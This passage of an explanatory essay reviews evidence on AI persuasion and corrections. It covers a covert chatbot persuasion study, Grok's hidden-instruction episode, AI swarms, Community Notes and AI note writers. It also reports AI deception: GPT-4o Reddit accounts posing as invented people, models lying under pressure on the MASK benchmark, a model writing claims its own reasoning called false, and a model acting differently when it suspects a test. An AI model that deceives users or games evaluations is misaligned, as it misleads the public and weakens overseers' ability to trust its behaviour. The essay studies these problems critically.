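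### What public speech does not guarantee

In these experiments, the true side has advantages that it often lacks in public. The debaters are equally skilled and have the same number of words. In public, one side may have a better model, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion contests could come to depend on who has the strongest AI. Debates between two machines also provide little evidence about how a person would do when replying without AI.

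The judges were also trying to be right. Liu and colleagues paid an extra $0.50 for a correct verdict, and Khan and colleagues selected judges partly for the quality of their explanations. A voter gains almost nothing personally from judging a claim about a candidate correctly, and may enjoy believing a false one. The questions in the experiments usually had two possible answers, one known to be right, while a public argument can have more than two sides, or two that are both wrong.

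Above all, every judge heard both debaters to the end. The COVID-19 figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose everyone hears the misleading adviser, which lowers accuracy by 23.5 points, but some people hear the whole debate instead, which raises it by 6.9. For average accuracy to stay where it began, the share who hear both sides must be

23.5 ÷ (23.5 + 6.9) = 77%.

The conspiracy experiments gave 71% and 77%, although their subjects were different and the correction came after the lie. If only 40% of people heard both sides, as in the county clerk example, average accuracy would fall by about 11 points.

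## Machine persuasion observed outside the laboratory

Participants in the experiments described so far had agreed to listen, but outside the laboratory people decide whether to talk about politics with a machine, and mostly they don't. Researchers and journalists have looked for machine persuasion in everyday chatbot use, in an American election and in covert propaganda, and have found much less of it than the laboratory results suggest. But some of their methods could easily have missed it.

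### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most careful test, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, although the study paid participants. Participants first used the service for four weeks so they would become familiar with it and perhaps trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for eight weeks.

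In the covert group, the chatbot had private instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. It was told to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. At the end, one of those two had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

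| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Median words in the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. On the $1,500 payment, the margin of error ran from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

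### Why eight weeks achieved so little

After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or roughly twice per person.

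Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open versions. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who actually had a persuasive conversation, which is double the overall figure but less than a fifth of 0.36.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks before. Among those in the covert group who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. This figure is only suggestive, because people's choice of topics determined whether they were in this subgroup.

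Nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, because the team cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later when it saw how small the covert effect was. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 would have remained after a month, four times the covert effect.

The arguments were also very short. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict which people would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views changed no more. Short arguments may have little effect even when they recur often, which fits the finding that machines persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information.

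### What the choice of issue leaves open

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy case. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have settled views, and it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that has studied cash payments as a response to jobs lost to AI. A covert persuader would have fewer chances to bring up most other issues. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

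Because the instructions were restrained, the study may understate how persuasive a company could make its model. A determined company could train a model to be persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, instead of adding a paragraph to its instructions. It could also slant answers on many subjects at once, though that would give outsiders more chances to notice. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

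More importantly for counterspeech, the chatbot was arguing about a policy rather than spreading a falsehood. Changing someone's view of basic income may take a long argument, but a chatbot can give a voter the wrong polling address in one sentence. People who asked it where to vote would already be paying attention and would have little reason to argue with the answer. The experiment provides no evidence about how much harm that would do.

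It does show a difficulty with the supply condition. Nobody outside these conversations could have answered the chatbot, because nobody else saw what it wrote. Critics can read a slanted newspaper article, but here each reader received a different remark in private. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and check whether its answers become more political. Such an audit might have detected the instruction given to their own chatbot, since the instruction could affect people only by changing the chatbot's answers.

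The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still kept using it about as much as the other groups did, but the study paid them to, so it is hard to tell how many customers a real company would lose.

### A small effect on many people

Even a one-percentage-point effect could shift many votes, because a popular chatbot has a very large audience. Suppose a state with 5 million voters holds a ballot on basic income, and 1 million of the opponents use the same chatbot. If the one-point estimate is right, covert arguments would convert 10,000 of them. Each conversion moves a vote from one side to the other, so the gap would narrow by 20,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total. That would decide only a very close ballot, and the true effect could be zero or several times larger.

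An election between well-known candidates should be harder to influence. Political conversations with chatbots are also rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in only about 25 conversations (0.01%). People who do bring up politics are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

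Still, people who ask for a recommendation have invited persuasion, so the covert experiment provides little evidence about them. Any harm would be concentrated in a small number of conversations and would barely change an average over all users.

### When Grok changed the subject

At least one chatbot has already been given a hidden instruction. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments, as Velez and colleagues recount. Musk's company xAI, which developed Grok, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

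The change required access that only a system's owner or its staff have, whoever ordered it. An edit to a chatbot's instructions can alter its answers to everyone at once, while a propagandist on social media has to find an audience account by account. Critics of relying on Grok for corrections were worried about this concentration of power. Mendez ruled in the California case three months after the episode, and counted Grok among the tools for answering deepfakes.

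The attempt was so clumsy that people noticed it quickly. A question about baseball could get an answer about South Africa, and many of the replies were public posts that others could see and mock. Exposure worked here much as it did against Xavier Alvarez. But no one seems to have measured whether the replies changed anyone's beliefs, so the episode is evidence that an owner's system can push a political claim, but not that this persuades people. A subtler version, such as a chatbot relying on one set of sources and ignoring another, would have been much harder to spot, though the basic income experiment suggests that it would also have had less effect per conversation than an open argument.

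### AI in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent heavily in 2026 on advertisements made or altered with AI. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found at least 164 of them by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Spending on these ads had reached $137 million by mid-October (Wesleyan Media Project, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that the final spending total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

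Most of this money went on distribution. The September figures work out at nearly $500,000 per ad, far more than a short AI video costs to make, and campaigns still paid the usual price for viewers' attention. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all political ad spending for the cycle above $7 billion. That makes the AI share less than 3%, although the project can count only the AI ads it recognises. Recognising them can be hard, because more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they used AI, according to a report described by Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

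Republicans then did badly in the elections. An NPR report drew the obvious conclusion in its headline, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas. Tadepalli adds that polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, voters should have swung late towards the party that sent most of them.

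The results are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes, and he might have won by more. He also won despite a disadvantage in ordinary advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project counted $96 million spent on ads in that race in two weeks around the start of October, and only 27% of it favoured the Democratic side. Anyone who takes his victory as proof that AI ads don't work would have to conclude nearly the same about all the other ads.

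The polling argument has a similar problem. Nearly three quarters of the $187 million had been spent by mid-October, so the final polls would have included most of any effect the ads had. A gap between those polls and the result reflects changes in the last days and pollsters' mistakes about who would vote. If AI ads had moved voters by half a point, a four-point polling error would have hidden it.

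Democrats had also made the ads themselves an issue. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats were avoiding AI ads and portraying Republicans' use of them as a sign that the party could not be trusted. This counterspeech targeted the speaker instead of the claim. It may have worked, but Republicans may equally have lost for reasons unrelated to advertising. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment in which a campaign showed its AI ads only in randomly chosen areas.

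### Campaign chatbots

Advertisements don't allow a conversation, so they are a poor test of the conversational persuasion that worked so well in experiments. A few campaigns tried something closer to those experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text voters using campaign-approved material, hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but thought the chatbots would help voters feel heard.

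According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign targeted 100,000 voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay that long. Even if every reply led to a conversation as persuasive as the open conversation about basic income, which moved 21 people in 100, the campaign would win over about 360 voters. The real number would probably be lower, because people who reply to a campaign are often supporters already and most voters know more about candidates than about basic income.

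The rate comes from a single campaign and counts only replies, but some people may have been influenced by the first message without answering it. The rate could also rise if the chatbots became more interesting to talk to, or fall once every campaign had one.

### Covert influence operations

Governments and companies that hide their identity have more freedom to lie than a campaign does. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. As Tadepalli recounts, the first report covered five operations and rated each on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2. Many operations got no replies from anyone else, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

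Tadepalli also describes an investigation by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, which found hundreds of fake accounts opposing export controls and arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. He doubts that a stranger's one-line post has ever changed anyone's mind about this. He may be right, but nobody measured the posts' effect. For a reader who sees only a few posts, the accounts could matter less for their arguments than for creating the impression that many people agree.

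A developer's threat report can show what operators asked its model to do, which most outsiders cannot see. It cannot cover operators who use another company's model, run an open model on their own computers, or escape detection. Skilled operators are probably harder to catch, so the published cases may make operators in general look less competent than they are. A developer also has some interest in reporting that it stopped an abuse of its product before it did any harm. The scale used to rate operations measures how far they spread, not whether people believe them. An operation that reached 500 members of one town's neighbourhood group two days before a vote would score very low but could still send people to the wrong polling place.

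In one covert test, researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to write comments for accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings...* that the accounts changed people's minds more often than 98% of real users did. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI had contractors rate arguments it wrote in the style of the same forum. Part of the difference may come from lies that an ordinary experiment would not have allowed. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

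The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The study shows that machines can persuade people who don't know they are talking to one, and that made-up personal experiences may help. But members of the forum had asked strangers to change their minds, so the accounts did not have to attract an audience first.

### Scarce attention or hidden success

Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments have already volunteered their attention and trust the chatbot by default, whereas a canvasser has to start talking before the door closes. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and he expects attention to remain the limit for the foreseeable future. The low exposure in the basic income study and the 1.7% reply rate support this view.

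Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, is more worried but largely agrees about the present. Linch places current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at real-world persuasion, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch adds that people in persuasion-heavy industries seem to use AI about as much as other office workers, while software engineers, whose AI tools match professionals at many tasks, use it far more. Companies would presumably have noticed if chatbots already sold better than good salespeople.

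The disagreement is mostly about what comes next and how reassuring the lack of evidence should be. Linch argues that persuasion could soon exceed the best human performance, and that laboratory studies may understate what models can do because ethical rules and practical limits restrain them. Successful covert persuasion would also leave little trace. The public learned of the Zurich accounts because academics ran them as a study, and an intelligence agency with the same results would have no reason to publish. This is a fair objection to treating threat reports as a complete record. But if every failure to find an effect were taken as a sign of skilful concealment, no evidence could count against the claim that covert persuasion is working. Hidden campaigns large enough to move national opinion should still show up in surveys, if not in a company's logs.

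AI swarms are groups of AI agents that work together through many online identities. A 2026 paper in *Science* raises the possibility of a swarm joining a community and gaining its members' trust over months before trying to influence anyone. This would get around the shortage of attention, because people already listen to those they regard as friends or neighbours. The evidence so far barely addresses this possibility.

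The basic income study offers a little evidence on trust. During the first four weeks, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Those who trusted it went on to move somewhat further than the others (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily have been chance. An assistant that helps plan a holiday is also a poor model for a member of a parents' group who has been giving sensible advice all year. The Zurich study caused a backlash by deceiving one community, and testing the swarm idea properly would mean deceiving real communities for months.

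Swarms could also persuade without arguing. Linch's definition of persuasion includes changing what people think others believe, which can make a belief come true. For example, generals who think all the other generals support a coup may join it. Researchers cannot measure this effect in a single conversation between one person and one chatbot. It is also hard to counter with more speech, since there may be no false statement to rebut. Each post might be a sincere-sounding opinion, and only the apparent number of people who hold it would be false. Holmes proposed to test an idea by its power to win acceptance, and a swarm can fake that acceptance. The useful reply would be to prove that the accounts are fake, which requires data that usually only the platform has.

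People's limited attention currently protects them from most machine persuasion, but Simon points out that it also limits beneficial uses. A chatbot can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory only if that person agrees to talk to it. If a county clerk used a chatbot to text the 3,000 voters misled about their polling place, 51 would reply at the rate that campaign reported. Many more voters would probably read the first message, so the clerk should include the correct address in it.

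## Corrections on platforms, by people and by machines

Once a correction is attached to a post, everyone who opens the post can see it without having to start a conversation. The largest system of this kind is Community Notes, which Twitter launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch and kept after it became X. Volunteers write short notes, usually citing a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it beneath the post if it passes. X publishes the notes and ratings, so researchers can measure how many notes are produced and how many people they reach in ordinary use.

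### How X chooses notes

If a majority vote decided which notes appeared, the political side with more volunteers could control the results. X instead looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree with each other. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

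A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The term *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency. The system uses past ratings to place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, at positions *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they are opposed. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the approval that neither leniency nor shared viewpoint explains, and X uses it as the note's score.

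The system picks the values that best fit the actual ratings, with a penalty on large values. As Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings*, the penalty on the score is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when either could explain a note's approval, the system attributes most of it to viewpoint. The penalty also works like adding about nine ratings of zero, which holds down the scores of notes with few real ratings. To appear, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass some further checks.

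Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all raters have average leniency, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. If those values stay fixed, the formula gives these results for four invented notes.

| Ratings | Score | Viewpoint | High enough to appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 helpful, 5 from each side | 0.42 | 0 | Yes |
| 10 helpful, all from the +1 side | 0.12 | 0.58 | No |
| 5 helpful from the +1 side, 5 not helpful from the −1 side | 0.16 | 0.42 | No |
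| 6 helpful, 3 from each side | 0.32 | 0 | No |

In the top row, each rating is 0.8 above the baseline of 0.2, and the penalty reduces the score to 0.8 × 10 ÷ (10 + 8.97) = 0.42. The note in the bottom row also has unanimous support from both sides, but it stays hidden because it has only six ratings.

This caution probably hides many good notes. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that failed only because their scores were too low. About a third would have qualified if they had kept receiving similar ratings. But 44% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

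Opponents can also organise to block a note. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel operator who asked the channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on the operator's own post. The note had earned helpful status within about three hours but lost it about a day after the appeal.

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least on medical subjects. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate.

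### What a note does to a post

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts from 2023 for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared each post that got a note with a weighted mix of posts without notes that had spread in the same way until the note appeared.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
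|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −45.7% | −11.4% |
| Likes | −43.5% | −13.0% |
| Replies | −22.9% | −7.3% |
| Views | −14.0% | −5.7% |

The effects over a post's whole life are much smaller because most of the spread came before the note. On average, a noted post would have received 2,230 reposts without the note, which prevented 254 of them. If those 254 were 45.7% of the reposts still to come when the note appeared, about 556 remained and 75% had already happened. An equally persuasive note that appeared after only a quarter of the reposts would have cut the total by 34%.

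The same arithmetic for views suggests that about 1.7 million of the average noted post's 2.7 million views came before the note. Most of those readers will see the correction only if they return to the post. In the conspiracy experiments, a correction had to reach 71% to 77% of misled people to restore average belief. Only about 37% of the average noted post's views came after the note, and many of those were probably from people seeing the post for the first time.

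Some users also delete a post once it has a note. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% and increased the odds of deletion by 103%. If 5% of users would have deleted their post anyway, a 103% increase in the odds raises that share to about 10%.

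The platform-wide effect also depends on how many posts get a note. In the sample Slaughter and colleagues studied, 16.9% did. If those posts had as many reposts as the others, notes would have reduced all reposts in the sample by 0.169 × 11.4%, or about 1.9%. The reduction would be larger if noted posts were more popular, but the sample leaves out every misleading post on which nobody proposed a note. Laprevotte cites research on the programme's gradual introduction that found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

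### How many posts get a note, and when

Nobody has a complete list of misleading posts, so Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had doubted enough to ask Grok about in January and February 2026. Volunteers or AI writers had proposed notes on 15.6% of them, but only 3.3% of the posts had a displayed note. Weighted by likes, a rough measure of audience, the share with a displayed note was 5.3%.

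Many of the posts were true and needed no correction, but Grok classified about 9,260 of them as false. Only 968 posts had a displayed note, so notes covered at most about 10% of the posts Grok classified as false.

Notes also take a long time to appear. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined posts that users asked Grok about in spring 2025. They found that the first proposed note came a median of 10 hours after the post, and the first helpful one 21 hours after it. Professional fact-checking is slower still. In the 2022 midterms, according to a study Laprevotte cites, the median fact-check came four days after a false story first appeared.

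This system would handle the polling-place rumour badly. A note needs about ten ratings in practice, so a post that circulates in one neighbourhood may never attract enough volunteers to rate its note. Even if it did, a rumour posted on Sunday morning might not get its note until early on Monday, after most of the neighbours had read the rumour.

### Meta changes its approach

In 2025 Meta stopped using professional fact-checkers in the United States and began testing notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, starting from X's open-source algorithm. According to Laprevotte, Meta reported publishing only 6% of proposed notes, and the system proved too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries.

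Volunteers also rely on professionals more than this change implies, because their notes often cite professional fact-checks and news reports. If fact-checkers publish less without Facebook's money, volunteers will have fewer sources to cite.

### Notes written by AI

X accepted its first AI note writer in September 2025. Developers connect their systems to a feed of posts that users have questioned, and the systems propose notes for human volunteers to rate. A year later, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than before, counting notes by both people and AI. Most of the AI notes came from X's own system, the Community Writer, which uses versions of Grok. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, according to Miller and colleagues, who work on the system.

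Raters generally like AI notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the first seven months by the think tank R Street Institute, found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, although the AI and human notes were on different posts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones.

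The AI's lower figure probably reflects timing. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. Individual raters preferred the AI notes. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among politically neutral raters and smaller among those nearer either political extreme, especially on the right. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still scored slightly higher, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

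Ratings don't measure accuracy directly, though, and participants in the persuasion experiments were poor judges of it. Raters can check a note's links, but X trained its main writing model on which notes people had found helpful, so the model could learn to write notes that raters like for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. R Street gives the example of a note that correctly explained a meme character's origin under a post that was only a joke.

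AI has so far increased the coverage of notes more than their speed. If the number of posts with notes in Wack and Warren's sample had been 86% higher, about 94% of the posts would still have had none. A machine can write a note within minutes, but it typically receives a post through X's largest feed about three hours after publication, and human raters then need time to assess the note. R Street found that notes waited a median of about six hours for a first verdict, whether a person or a machine had written them.

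Laprevotte used past data to test a different selection rule, which would publish a note once its support was stronger than that of several notes X had already displayed. The rule would have published 35,945 more notes, but it was only about an hour faster for notes that X also displayed. X could save more time by displaying AI notes immediately, but then nobody would check them first.

### Asking Grok

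Grok can answer without waiting for raters. A user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer, typically within three minutes. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots on X.

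Verification requests came a median of six hours after the post, so the total delay is much longer than three minutes. The answers also reach few people. Bobek and colleagues found that the median Grok reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts, so it mostly informs the person who asked. A displayed note can reach a million people.

Unlike Community Notes, Grok can tell readers that a post is true. X never displays notes that do this, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time. Since people tend to doubt true news more than they believe false news, a quick confirmation may be as useful as a correction.

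Grok's accuracy is harder to judge. In a recent comparison that Wack and Warren describe, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. In an earlier comparison of 100 posts the gap was wider, with Grok agreeing on 54.5% and the fact-checkers on 64.0%. Grok may therefore be nearly as consistent with fact-checkers as they are with one another, but fact-checkers disagree so often that this is a low standard. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time and opposite ratings 13.6% of the time. Only 30% of the Grok answers Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link, which makes it hard for readers to settle such disagreements.

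Chatbots have particular trouble with breaking news, where reliable evidence is scarce. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting answers. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports similar failures in March 2026. Other chatbots have this problem too. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims in the news that January, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

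In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that these fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. Knowing that it came from Perplexity had no such effect. On X, the people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If each side trusts only the chatbot it prefers, identical answers from the two could still convince different people.

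Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou. In the three months after Grok's introduction, requests for notes, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the levels expected from earlier trends. The study had no comparable platform without Grok, so something else may have caused the fall. If Grok did cause it, X lost some corrections that every later reader could see and gained answers that few people read.

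### Machine-written replies

Some researchers have used AI to reply to hateful posts, which may not contain any false claim. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which a language model wrote replies tailored to each post. These replies could make users' later posts more toxic, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posting. People may resent a tailored reply more than a standard warning, though this is only a guess. The result is about behaviour, so it doesn't show that the replies strengthened anyone's belief in a falsehood.

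Cima and colleagues tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic Reddit comments with a small version of Llama 2. Giving the model the preceding conversation and some of the commenter's earlier comments made the replies seem more persuasive to human judges, but several more elaborate kinds of tailoring made them worse. The model was old by 2026, and the judges were not the people who had written the toxic comments.

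AI could instead help people write their own replies. Li, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, asked 550 people to answer posts that were sceptical of vaccines. People with AI help rated their replies as more effective than people writing alone did (about 6.1 out of 7, compared with 5.7), but felt the tone was less their own. They were no more willing to post the replies. AI help therefore did little for the supply condition here, perhaps because arguing with strangers in public is unpleasant even with a good draft.

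### Dependence on a few models

In August 2025, when Judge Mendez counted Community Notes and Grok as two ways to answer deepfakes, X had not yet accepted its first AI note writer. By June 2026, versions of Grok were writing about half of the notes X displayed. A gap in Grok's information, or a bias in the sources it uses, can now affect both tools.

Human raters provide some protection, since they can reject a slanted note before the public sees it. Grok's replies receive no such check, so users saw the "white genocide" answers as soon as Grok posted them. X has published the Community Writer's code and prompts, which helps outsiders look for deliberate bias, but the code and prompts don't fully explain the underlying model's judgements.

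Raters also can't fix omissions, because they can reject only notes that someone has proposed. If a model consistently proposes no notes on misleading posts about its owner or a particular country, a person has to notice and write them. People still do much of this work. In June 2026, 30% of the posts with a displayed note had no AI proposal. But if volunteers keep leaving because AI seems to be doing the job, more of the posts it misses will go without a note.

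## Safeguards in AI systems that have been tested

Community Notes and Grok respond to false claims after publication. Developers can also act earlier by limiting the claims a model generates, or warn people as they receive its persuasive messages. Both approaches address the effect condition, and researchers have tested several versions with people. The evidence for safeguards on supply and reach, such as marks that show where a message came from, is more indirect.

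### Models that assert only what they can support

*Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021), published a year before ChatGPT, made an early and detailed proposal. Laws against fraud and perjury usually depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a machine. The paper therefore suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. A chatbot that tells people to vote at the library while the county's website still lists the school would breach this standard, regardless of what the model knew or intended. Under the proposal, one kind of institution would certify systems before release, and another would rule on complaints afterwards.

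The proposal separates narrow truthfulness, which covers single statements, from broad truthfulness, which also rules out paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Scoring claims one by one can test only the narrow kind. An evaluator could test the broad kind by questioning readers before and after they read a whole argument, and failing the model if they end up believing something false. The three true sentences about the library would fail, because readers would go to the wrong building. This test needs human readers and a question with a known answer, so it would cost far more than having a model score claims.

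Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes an approximate test that takes less work. Other models ran about 4,100 investigations of its behaviour and scored, among other things, whether it left out facts that the user would clearly find important. Mythos 5.1 did about as well on this as other recent Claude models. The measure covers omissions of every kind, so it is weak evidence about one-sided arguments in particular.

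A model that asserts only supported claims must decline to answer when it lacks support for an answer. On a factual test without web access, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A voter who asks where to vote is worse off with a confidently stated wrong address than with no answer.

### Honesty under pressure

A model can answer a neutral question correctly and still write something false when told to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. The test first asks a model a factual question several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes. It then gives the model a reason to answer differently, such as a request to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. If the second answer conflicts with the belief, the test counts it as a lie. A model that gives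 the same wrong answer both times counts as honest but inaccurate.

In March 2025, ten leading models lied at rates from 27% to 63%, according to a summary of *The MASK Benchmark*. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. Instructing models to "always be honest" improved honesty by only about 12%.

Scores have since risen a great deal, and the best models on Scale Labs' public *MASK* leaderboard now avoid lying about 96% of the time. But the leaderboard counts evasive answers, and answers from models with no stable belief, as not lying. Scale Labs says these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model that scores 96% may have stated the truth only 61% to 71% of the time. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a blog post that welcomes the trend, objects to this scoring.

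Whether evasion is a fault depends on the request. A model that refuses to write disinformation is working as its developer intended. A model that answers vaguely when a voter asks about a false rumour has not lied, but it has left the rumour uncorrected.

Progress can also reverse. Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, was less honest on this test than other recent Claude models. When instructed to in its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), it wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its private reasoning described the claims as false but the request as "low-harm". The law mostly leaves such falsehoods to counterspeech because they do each listener little harm. But a model that assesses each conversation separately may make the same judgement thousands of times for the same operator.

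Models may also behave better in tests than in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the successor model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. Cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

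An operator who wants to mislead people can leave out the instruction that made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Refusals that a developer trains into the model are harder to remove, and they can improve. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than Opus 4.8 in the company's election tests.

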